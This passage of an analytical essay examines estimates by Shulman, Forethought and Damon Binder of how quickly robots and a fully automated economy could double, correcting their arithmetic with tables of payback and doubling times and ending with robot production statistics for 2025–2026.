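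Robots would take longer to repay their cost. Shulman put a factory worker's pay at $50,000 a year and guessed that a robot that matched the best workers and worked around the clock could produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. If the robot cost $50,000, like some of the better industrial robots, it would repay that within months. It would take three months if the robot produced $200,000 a year, which is about four times a worker's pay for four times the hours.

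Patel pointed out that this is a financial return. Shulman agreed and said the physical return would diverge from it. The financial return is what an owner earns by replacing a worker, while the physical return is how much new equipment the robots can build. For example, a chip could earn $16,800 a week by drafting contracts without producing any new chips.

To estimate the physical return, Shulman first lowered the assumed cost of a robot. He removed wages for human mental work, which AI systems would replace, and allowed for mass production and better designs. He thought these changes could cut costs tenfold or more, perhaps to $5,000 per robot. Materials and robot time would still cost something.

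He then raised his cost estimate again, because rapid growth increases the factory cost per robot. Suppose a factory costs $100 million, lasts ten years and makes 1,000 robots a year. Spread over all 10,000 robots, the factory adds $10,000 to the cost of each. But if the whole industrial system is to double in one year, its owners must build a second factory within that year and spread its cost over only 1,000 robots, which adds $100,000 to the cost of each. The first factory will keep making robots for nine more years, but those robots will come too late for the first doubling.

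Shulman judged that the savings could offset this tenfold increase in capital costs. He concluded that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and that the doubling time would then fall to months.

The tenfold increase applies only to a doubling time of one year. If robots doubled in six months, the factory's whole cost would be spread over half a year's output, and the increase would be twentyfold. The last column of the table corrects for this by finding the payback time that is consistent with the factory charge it implies. Both columns assume that a robot produces $200,000 a year and that its entire price pays for factories and equipment, which is pessimistic.

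| Fall in the robot's $50,000 cost | Payback with a tenfold factory charge (months) | Payback with a matching factory charge (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 19 |
| Threefold | 10 | 11 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 6 |

Shulman's conclusion still holds after the correction if costs fall tenfold. He gave no detailed basis for that figure, but it is not outlandish. In the data Forethought collected, hardware industries needed between one and two and a half doublings of production to halve their costs. At that rate, a tenfold fall would require production to grow between 10-fold and 300-fold, and Shulman imagined robot production growing more than a thousandfold. However, those industries made their savings over years, and a robot industry that doubled every few months would have to make them much faster.

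### What American factories produce

In the Forethought analysis, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two estimates of their own. For one, they compared the cost of a factory's buildings and equipment with its yearly value added, which is its sales minus what it spends on materials and services.

Forethought gives value added of $2.6 billion in 2022 and physical capital of $5.4 billion for American manufacturing as a whole, but both figures must be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, puts value added at $2,684 billion for that year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED page *Gross Domestic Product*. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's capital data, gives $5,464 billion for manufacturing. The error doesn't change the result, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor.

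Forethought's summary table also prints the ratio upside down, with value added on top. The payback time is:

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

Forethought treats the payback time of 2.1 years as a doubling time of about two years. With continuous reinvestment and no wear, the doubling time would be 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. If manufacturing's capital wears out at 8 percent a year, a plausible average for equipment and buildings together, about $440 billion of the value added only replaces old capital. This raises the payback time to 2.4 years and the doubling time to 1.7.

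The capital figure also includes software and research, which the bureau counts as fixed assets. Chemical manufacturers, which include drug companies, hold 27 percent of the manufacturing total. Leaving out their research would shorten the payback time, but one would then also have to leave out the profits from it.

A bigger concern is that people did much of the work. Forethought says that labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Across all manufacturing, employees received $1,254 billion in 2022 (FRED, *Compensation of employees*), or 47 percent of value added. Machines could produce the same output without people only if the owners also bought robots.

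Robots might not lengthen the payback time very much. NIST, the US standards agency, counts 15.2 million people employed in manufacturing in 2022. Replacing each of them with a $100,000 robot would cost about $1.5 trillion and raise the payback time from 2.0 years, on the official figures, to 2.6. If each robot covered three shifts, a third as many would be enough, and the payback time would be 2.2 years.

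Forethought expects factories to more than make up for this by running day and night. That seems likely for machine shops, but refineries, steelworks and many chemical plants already run around the clock, so they would gain much less.

Forethought's largest adjustment is for better management. It thinks very capable AI systems running factories could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. It bases this on how much more the best workers and firms produce than average ones. This evidence is weak, because a good worker may produce twice as much as an average one without getting twice as much out of each machine. If a press already runs at full speed all day, a better operator can raise its output only by reducing stoppages and scrap.

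### What a robot earns

Forethought's other estimate resembles Shulman's. It imagines that self-copying humanoid robots drop from the sky tomorrow. They cost the same as today's robots, can do every physical task a person can, and have unlimited AI systems to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robots work three times as many hours and are twice as productive as the average worker, so each produces

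$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

Humanoid robots now cost between $30,000 and $150,000, and Forethought assumes $100,000. Dividing that by $240,000 a year gives a payback time of 0.42 years, or five months. The summary table again has the ratio upside down. The full range of prices gives 1.5 to 7.5 months. With continuous reinvestment, a five-month payback time means a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

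At $40,000 for a 2,000-hour year, manual labour costs $20 an hour, so a $100,000 robot costs as much as 5,000 hours of it. The robot does the equivalent of 12,000 hours of work a year, so it could make a copy of itself in five months if manual labour were all that went into a robot. But robots also require machine tools, furnaces and buildings, and faster workers would not shorten the time a furnace takes to heat steel.

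Forethought accepts that five months is too short, partly because of the factory costs that Shulman described. Today's price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, as if the manufacturer were renting the factory. If manufacturers now write off factories over ten years, that share would be ten times larger with a one-year doubling time and five times larger with a two-year doubling time.

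Forethought argues that robots could still repay their cost with a two-year doubling time, because they would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, while factory costs would rise only fivefold. But two years is only 4.8 times as long as five months, so the robots' output would rise slightly less than factory costs. They would then fall just short of repaying their cost if their entire price went towards factories, but only part of it does.

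How much longer the payback time becomes depends on the size of that part. If *s* is the share of the price that pays for factories and equipment, the payback time *T*, in years, satisfies

2.4*T* = (1 − *s*) + 10*s*/*T*

The left side is what a robot produces in that time, measured in robots at today's price, and the right side is what a new robot then costs. This treats the payback time as the doubling time, as Forethought does. If the owners reinvest continuously, the robots and factories grow at the rate *g* that satisfies *g*(1 + 10*sg*) = 2.4.

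| Share of the price that pays for factories | Forethought's method (months) | Doubling time with continuous reinvestment (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 |
| 20% | 13 | 10 |
| 50% | 19 | 14 |
| All | 24 | 19 |

Even a small capital share makes a large difference to the doubling time. Writing off manufacturing's $5,464 billion of capital over ten years would cost about 20 percent of each year's value added. If robot makers and their suppliers resemble the average manufacturer, the 20 percent row is the most realistic, and the number of robots would double in 10 to 13 months.

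Forethought also expects faster construction to be more expensive. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and Forethought says that a five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks, or 50 times faster. That figure looks exaggerated. If construction took two and a half months, the factory would have another two and a half months to make robots, and builders would need to work only five to ten times faster than today.

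Builders may not need to speed up factory construction. If factories account for 20 percent of the robot's price, each takes a year to build, and nobody pays extra for speed, the doubling time with continuous reinvestment rises from 10 months to about 13. Construction lags therefore rule out doubling every few months but still allow doubling in about a year.

Forethought then shortens its estimate again, because AI systems would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. If their pay is half the cost, the doubling time would halve. The resulting estimate is about a year or less, though Forethought gives it less weight than the one from manufacturing data.

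### One year or a few?

Forethought puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in its main text but "on the order of a few years" in the appendix, which then uses about one year in its next calculation. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note, and the longer figure may be a slip. With the corrections above, the two methods give roughly one to two years before any savings from AI management or engineering, so "a few years" is too slow unless those savings fail to appear and other delays add up.

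Forethought thinks the doubling time would be towards the short end of its estimates, because people would help build the early robots and existing factories could switch to making them. It also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But these arguments apply only while robots are a small part of the economy. Like thread grinders during the war, robots could multiply quickly while their makers took materials and labour from other products, but not once robots and their factories made up most of industry.

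The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. This is weak evidence of how fast self-copying robots could multiply, because manufacturers were meeting ordinary demand and had no reason to use all their output to build more robots.

### Why today's prices can mislead

Both methods use today's prices, which full automation would change. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only because employers would otherwise have to pay people to do it. Once robots were plentiful, competition would push that value down. If it fell to $24,000 a year and the price of a robot fell to $50,000, the payback time would rise from 5 months to 25, even though each robot could still build as many new robots as before.

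The manufacturing estimate has a similar problem. Value added includes profits from brands and patents, which do not measure how much equipment a factory could make. The average for all manufacturing is therefore only a rough guide to factories that make equipment. American manufacturers also spend most of their effort on goods such as food, fuel and medicines, which do not add to the capital stock.

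Today's prices can also make automated factories look slower than they would be. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* points out that companies' accounts include many costs that exist only because they employ people. A mining company, for example, pays for lunches, managers' offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs in its vehicles. A company with no human workers would need none of these.

Both methods also leave out most suppliers, since they assume that a growing factory can buy all the steel and electricity it needs at today's prices. NIST estimates that manufacturing directly accounts for 11.4 percent of the American economy, or about 24 percent including its purchases from other industries. More than half of the value of factory goods therefore comes from outside manufacturing, including from mines, power stations and transport firms. Construction companies, which build the factories,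 are also outside manufacturing.

These industries need their own capital, which would also have to grow. According to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, the United States had $33.7 trillion of private capital other than housing in 2022, and manufacturing held 16 percent of it. If manufacturers had to reproduce the entire $33.7 trillion from their own value added, the payback time would be 12.5 years instead of 2.

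That is far too pessimistic, because automated industry would not need to copy shops, offices and hospitals, and builders and other suppliers would do part of the work. But a payback time for manufacturing alone is too optimistic if mines and power stations take longer to repay their cost. To find the right figure, we have to trace each purchase back through the supply chain. Binder does this with official data and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This is close to Forethought's estimate, but the two are not entirely independent, because Binder was one of the people who suggested the manufacturing method to Forethought.

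## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

A fully automated economy that kept today's American production methods could double in about 9 to 18 months, depending mainly on how many hours a week its factories ran. If it switched to methods that suit cheap robot labour, it might double in four to eight months. Both estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, who applied von Neumann's model of a growing economy to official data on American industry. His calculation also shows how toolmakers could replace their own machines in a month while the whole economy took about a year to double.

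### Von Neumann's growth model

Von Neumann presented his model in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). The abstract of a 1971 reprint describes an economy in which goods are made mainly from one another, sometimes in a circle. Machines help make steel, for example, and steel goes into machines. There can be more ways of making things than there are goods, so part of the problem is finding which ones the economy should use.

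Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. A household can be treated as a process that takes in food and supplies labour. Replacing households with processes that make robots and computers gives a model of a fully automated economy.

*Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes an economy in which production recipes never change and firms decide only how much of each process to run. The aim is for every good to grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. Suppose an economy starts the year with 100 tonnes of steel and 50 machines, and ends it with 130 tonnes and 60 machines. Steel has grown 1.3-fold but machines only 1.2-fold, so next year the economy can run every process at 1.2 times the scale, with 10 tonnes of steel to spare. If it makes a little less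 steel and more machines, the two ratios might meet at 1.24. The highest ratio that all goods can reach together gives the economy's maximum growth rate, also known as the von Neumann growth rate.

This rate matters even for an economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) mentions "turnpike theorems", which show that the best long-run path runs close to the path of fastest balanced growth. To grow as much as possible, an economy should first change its mix of industries and then expand at the maximum rate, just as a driver on a long trip does best to take the motorway for most of the way, even if it means a detour at each end.

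### From official accounts to a growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could mobilise again for a war with the Soviet Union. The government takes years to compile the detailed tables, so the latest describe 2017. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the 398 industries whose products the tables also track separately. He needs four kinds of figure for each one:

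- Flow inputs are the goods an industry uses up, such as the steel that goes into each dollar's worth of cars.
- Capital needed is the equipment and buildings an industry must have to produce a dollar's worth of output a year.
- Wear is the part of that capital the industry has to replace each year.
- Hours of use determine how much a plant gets out of its capital. A factory that doubles its output by running longer needs half as much capital per unit.

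If the whole economy grows at a rate *g*, the output of each industry has to cover three uses:

output = goods used up in production + replacements for wear + *g* × the stock of that good in use

For all 398 industries together, this becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is the list of outputs, and *A*, *D* and *B* are tables of the flow inputs, wear and capital needed per dollar of output. Only one value of *g* lets every industry have a positive output, and this is the maximum growth rate. The equation leaves nothing for people to consume.

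Binder assumes that equipment wears out with age, regardless of how heavily it is used. This is reasonable for buildings and pipelines but less so for machines with moving parts. He calculates that if wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points for plants running day and night, and by 9 points for plants that never stopped. These are small reductions from rates of 85 and 138 percent a year, respectively.

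### An economy with two industries

A small example shows why an economy grows more slowly than its machine factories could on their own. Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy, and nothing wears out. A factory that makes one machine a year needs 0.2 machines as equipment and uses 0.5 units of energy a year. A power plant that makes one unit of energy a year needs two machines.

If the machine works got its energy free, each machine would make five more a year, so the works would double in 0.693 / 5 years, or 1.7 months.

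But the economy also has to build power plants. For each machine it makes in a year, it needs 0.2 machines in the machine works and another 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the power plants, or 1.2 in total. The growth rate is therefore 1 / 1.2, or 0.83 a year, and the economy doubles every 10 months.

An economy with 120 machines would have 20 in the machine works and 100 in the power plants. The 20 would make 100 new machines a year, using all the energy that the other 100 supplied. Five out of every six new machines would have to go to power plants to keep the two industries in balance.

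| Change to the economy | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 10.0 |
| Machine works need half as much equipment | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Power plants need half as much equipment | 1.43 | 5.8 |
| Both need half as much equipment | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| A tenth of all machines wear out each year | 0.73 | 11.3 |

Doubling the productivity of the factories that make machines would shorten the doubling time by less than a month, because most machines are elsewhere in the economy. Improving power plants would speed up growth more.

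### Results with today's production methods

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace workers. He also compares four levels of use, from the hours that plants keep now to every hour of the week. The figures for factories come from a Census Bureau survey. The table gives doubling times in months.

| How plants run | Free labour | Robots at $30,000 | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
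|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Day and night, with normal stops | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Every hour of the week | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could maintain machines and change tools faster than people. Equipment would still have to stop sometimes to cool.

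In the central case, a robot costs $30,000, runs almost continuously, and replaces four workers who each cost $70,000 a year. Robots therefore cost about ten cents for each dollar of yearly physical labour they replace. Replacing any worker, physical or not, also takes computing to do the work of the brain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that a million billion operations a second might be enough to match one brain. On that basis, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could provide the computing to replace about 130 workers.

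Both assumptions could be too optimistic. Forethought puts the cost of a robot at $100,000, about three times the cost assumed here, but growth would still fall between the central case and the tenfold one. The computing estimate is much less certain, because Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If Binder's figure is in the middle of that range, the requirement could be a hundred times higher, far beyond the last column of the table.

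In his August 2026 essay, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but this does not match his own results. At today's working hours, such an increase lowers the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and adds ten months to the doubling time, though the economy would still double in about two years.

The fastest-growing economy would also look very different from today's.

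| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share of output would be about 16 times what it is now. Robots and data centres would take up only 2 percent of output, so the economy in the central case would double barely more slowly than if labour were free. These shares are in today's dollars, and prices would change greatly in such an economy.

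Tables for other rich countries give similar results. Binder made a simpler calculation with 45 industries for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With free labour and present working hours, the German economy would double in 1.8 years, the American in 1.3 and the French in 1.0. Binder set aside the faster results for Ireland and the United Kingdom because multinational firms report profits in Ireland that they earned with equipment elsewhere, and the British capital data appear to be faulty.

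The detailed American tables give a growth rate of 0.61 a year, while the simpler calculation gives 0.54. Binder attributes the gap to the simpler calculation dividing the economy into fewer industries, which mixes fast-growing ones with slow ones. The two calculations also use different capital data, so the number of industries may not explain the whole difference.

### How construction delays slow growth

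A machine that starts work today left the factory some time ago, when the economy was smaller. If the delay is *τ* years and the economy grows at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gτ*). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*)

where *a* is the growth rate with no delay.

The two-industry economy has *a* = 0.83. With a six-month delay, one can find *g* by guessing and correcting. A guess of 0.6 gives 0.83 × e^(−0.3), or about 0.617. Putting 0.617 back into the formula gives 0.612, and after a few more rounds *g* settles at 0.613. The delay raises the doubling time from 10 months to 13.6.

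Delays matter more when growth is faster. If energy were free, a six-month delay would raise the machine works' doubling time from 1.7 months to 4.3. Making its equipment twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with the delay it would shorten it only to 3.1 months.

Part 1 uses one delay for buildings and another for everything else. The table gives doubling times in months for the central case, with plants running day and night.

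| Delay for buildings | Equipment takes 5 weeks | Equipment takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 13 |
| 3 months | 12 | 14 |
| 6 months | 13 | 14 |
| 1 year | 14 | 15 |
| 2 years | 17 | 18 |

Binder counts about half the construction time as delay, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones wait only briefly before the factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, so the delay was about 12 weeks. Most factories take one to two years, which means a delay of six to twelve months. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months, but for his headline figures he assumes a more cautious delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

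Wartime construction would have been fast enough for growth of this kind. Willow Run's first bomber flew 17 months after ground-breaking. That implies a delay of about eight and a half months, for which the table gives a doubling time of 13 to 14 months. However, the plant then needed another 19 months to reach its planned rate, and Part 1 doesn't account for such a slow start. If the slow start had the same effect as a two-year delay, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

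In Part 3 of his series, Binder refined the delays by giving every industry its own construction time and adding a start-up period for 19 of them, including chipmaking, refining and metal production. The resulting growth rate was 0.68 a year, which means doubling in about 12 months. He compares this with 0.63 from the simpler method, although Part 1 gives 0.66 for the same delays. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

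With the headline delays and an allowance for costlier minerals and fuels, the central growth rate falls to 0.45 a year at today's working hours (doubling in 18 months), 0.59 with plants running day and night (14 months), and 0.95 if they never stop (9 months). These rates assume owners reinvest everything, so any consumption would slow growth further.

### Why machine tools can pay back in a month

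In Part 4, Binder measures each sector's payback time in the sector's own product. For example, a power plant's payback time is how long it takes to generate as much electricity as went into building it.

The two-industry economy shows why payback times can only set an upper limit on growth. Its machine works needs 0.2 machines for each machine it makes in a year, so it replaces its own equipment in 0.2 years. A power plant that supplies one unit of energy a year contains two machines, which took one unit of energy to make, so its energy payback is one year. Yet the whole economy needs 1.2 years to produce as many machines as it already has, because the machine works' payback leaves out the machines in the power plants, which the economy also has to build.

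Binder's results for the American economy assume automated plants that run day and night, with no offices or other things that only people need. The last column shows how fast each sector could double if no other sector delayed it.

| Sector | Payback (years) | Payback (days) | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 41 | 28 |
| Electricity generation | 0.082 | 30 | 21 |
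| Machine-tool manufacturing | 0.079 | 29 | 20 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 19 | 13 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 18 | 13 |
| Material-handling equipment | 0.046 | 17 | 12 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 10 | 7 |
| Whole economy | 0.87 | 317 | 220 |

The whole economy's payback time is almost eight times as long as that of its slowest listed sector, and no single industry accounts for the difference. Toolmakers need buildings, trucks and electricity as well as machine tools, and the firms that supply these need equipment of their own. Even when Binder made all energy free in the model, the growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

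The 29 days for machine tools is probably too short. It includes the machine tools in toolmakers' plants and the few that wear out making the rest of their equipment, but not the buildings, cranes or computers. Binder's capital data also cover only about 70 broad industries, and each detailed industry is assigned the figure for its group. A machine-tool plant is therefore assumed to have the same equipment per dollar of output as the average machinery maker, although it probably owns more machine tools than a firm that assembles pumps or tractors. If wartime toolmakers owned a tenth of the country's machine tools, they took 6.6 months to produce the equivalent of their own, about seven times as long.

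### Faster growth with other methods

The results in Part 1 assume that robots take over workers' jobs and nothing else changes. But managers chose today's methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In Part 3, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if firms changed their methods, using only present or past technology.

He is most confident about removing costs that exist only because companies employ people. The largest savings come from offices, whether firms own or rent them. Removing these costs alone apparently raises the central growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year, before accounting for construction delays.

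Better management adds less. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average one. Binder assumes that AI systems could close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects things like location and pricing. He also assumes that half of the gain would only save labour, which would already be cheap. The result is far smaller than Forethought's twofold to fourfold reduction in the doubling time, and it is better supported by evidence.

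Cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly

price × (return on other investments + share worn out each year)

Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while another does the same job, costs $50 and lasts five. If other investments return 5 percent a year, the durable machine costs about $8 a year and the cheap one $12.50. If they return 70 percent, the durable machine costs $73 and the cheap one $45. A firm in a fast-growing economy would therefore buy the cheap machine, even though it would need replacing much sooner.

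It is uncertain how far firms could go in this direction. A foundation has to carry its load, and a power line has to carry its current, no matter how soon they will be replaced. Binder's more ambitious figures come from the AI system Claude, which estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become. He says the figures are not based on empirical numbers.

Firms could also use more robots and fewer specialised machines. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. In his central case, half of all industries then cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half. He warns readers not to take these results too seriously, because he extrapolates from studies of how firms respond to small wage changes to a fall of 92 percent.

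Earlier managers used more labour and less equipment. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Firms kept replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but tied up more capital in each dollar of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is expensive to run when wages are high, but it would suit an economy with cheap robots.

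If the same ratio holds at ordinary working hours, an economy with 1947 methods and unlimited free labour could have doubled in less than seven months. The real economy of 1947 had far too few workers for that, but the result suggests that industry just after the war was better suited to copying itself than modern industry is.

The 1947 figure is less reliable than the 2017 figure. Binder had to combine the amount of capital industries held in 1947 with the mix of equipment they held in 1963. Factories were also busy after the war, and firms had invested little during the Depression, so they may have been getting unusually high output from their equipment. If the data cover only private capital, as most of Binder's 2017 figures do, they also leave out war plants the government still owned. All of these problems would make 1947 methods look better than they were.

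An automated economy could not rely on 1947 methods alone because they cannot make robots or chips, so Binder imagines five islands, each using the methods of a different year between 1947 and 2017. The 2017 island supplies robots and computing to the others. Otherwise, the islands trade only goods that have stayed similar, such as electricity and aluminium. He found 97 such goods among the 398, and a computer program chose the cheapest source for each. Heavy industry went mostly to the oldest methods, and most machinery to those of 1987.

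The table gives Binder's results with construction delays. They assume that permits take no time and that builders match the fastest projects on record.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without human-only costs | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
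| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

Binder estimates an overall growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which gives his range of four to eight months. The slower half of that range is easier to defend. The second row compares goods in physical units, such as tonnes of steel, and depends only on the change that Binder trusts most. The last row uses prices to compare machinery across decades, and its upper figure also depends on Claude's estimates, but even that figure does not imply a doubling time as short as four months.

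### How reliable are these estimates?

Binder's method avoids a serious problem with the payback estimates for robots, which depended on the wages robots would save. His model gives the same growth rate at any set of prices, as long as every customer pays the same price for the same good. For example, if the price of energy doubles in the two-industry economy, each dollar's worth of machines needs twice as many dollars' worth of energy, but each dollar's worth of energy needs only half as much equipment. The two changes cancel, and the growth rate stays at 0.83.

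But customers often pay different prices for the same product. Large factories usually pay less for a kilowatt-hour than shops do, so an aluminium smelter gets more electricity per dollar than the average customer. Because the tables record only dollars, they understate how many power stations an economy full of smelters would need, and the model will tend to overstate the economy's growth.

Broad industry groups can hide bottlenecks in a similar way. The capital data cover only about 70 industries, so a chip factory counts as needing the same capital per dollar of output as other electronics plants. Chip factories are exceptionally expensive, and critics have asked whether they would hold back the whole expansion. A model that uses averages for all electronics cannot answer that question. The averages could also make growth look too slow, since a broad group may include slow industries that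 a growing economy would hardly use.

Depreciation could also affect the estimate. Part 1 subtracts it from the value of capital, but a half-depreciated machine may work as well as a new one. Suppose the $1 million of equipment in the machine shop from the first section would cost $1.6 million to buy new. The shop's yearly output of $650,000 would then equal only 41 percent of the cost of a new shop. Nearly every machine would be new, so almost nothing would wear out at first. The shop would therefore grow by about 40 percent a year instead of 50, and its doubling time would rise from 1.4 years to 1.7. The correction for a whole economy could be larger or smaller.

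Assuming fixed production recipes is another simplification, but it has worked reasonably well over short periods. Binder reports that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence for the input-output accounting, but weaker evidence about an economy that doubles several times in five years, since Leontief's forecast covered a period of fairly ordinary growth. Binder expects changes in production methods to speed up growth on balance, and his results with older tables support this.

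Binder's calculations have had little independent checking. He published them as a series of online posts, and no peer-reviewed version seems to exist. He says that Claude helped with every part of the project and that he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the technical details, with heavy AI assistance. In May 2026 he moderately lowered the growth rates in Part 1 after making the robot and computing figures more realistic. None of this shows that the results are wrong. The basic calculation is standard and the data are public, so an economist could repeat it fairly easily.

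A larger uncertainty is whether every task would be automated. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The weak-link formula from Jones and Tonetti gives only a 3.6-fold rise if tasks cannot easily replace one another, mainly because it keeps everyone in their present job. Binder's answer is better if displaced workers can retrain, but retraining a lorry driver as an electrician, for example, takes time.

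The person who shared Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, and Binder partly agrees. He accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only because full automation might not happen.

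Binder's growth rates also describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output today, and in his model it would have to reach 17 percent before growth could settle at the maximum rate. He estimates this change would take several years.

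## How long would the changeover from today's industry take?

Binder estimates that if machines could do every job tomorrow, the United States would take four to five years to double its energy production, and then about half as long to double it again. Machines can't yet do every job, and the number of industrial robots in use doubles about every seven years. The length of the changeover therefore depends on how fast capable robots reach factories and how fast the economy can reorganize around them.

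### Where automation stands in late 2026

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. They installed over 600,000 robots that year, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Even if nobody scrapped a single robot, the total at the end of 2029 would be about 7.9 million, well short of double the 2025 total.

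China installed 59 percent of the world's new robots in 2025. Its metal and machinery industry, the branch closest to machine tools, installed 78,700, which was 44 percent more than the year before (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). Buyers in the United States and Canada ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, about 25 percent more than a year earlier, at an average price of about $66,000 each (American Machinist, *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands*, 2026).

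People still far outnumber robots, even in the most automated countries. South Korea has 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every eight, while Germany has 449 and China 166 (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*).

The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three conflicting counts for the first half of 2026, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) adds a fourth.

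| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 |

The groups that count humanoids probably define them differently. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts only about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use.

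Few of these robots do factory work. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* notes that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. In Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, IFR's secretary general says many buyers in 2025 were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen humanoids per plant. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

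The price of today's humanoids is weak evidence of what a robot that can do every manual job would cost. The Chinese company AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of almost $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 per robot, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. Binder's growth model assumes $30,000 and Forethought assumes $100,000, but both figures are for a robot that can do every manual job, which AgiBot's can't.

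Claims of unstaffed factories call for similar caution. In 2004, factories that ran some shifts unattended, such as Fanuc's, still needed people for wiring, maintenance and troubleshooting. At RoboFab, a newer factory, the American company Agility Robotics builds humanoid robots. It plans to employ 500 people there and eventually make 10,000 robots a year, or only 20 per employee.

### How fast could robot production grow?

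*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind the world makes and how quickly that number has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
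| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

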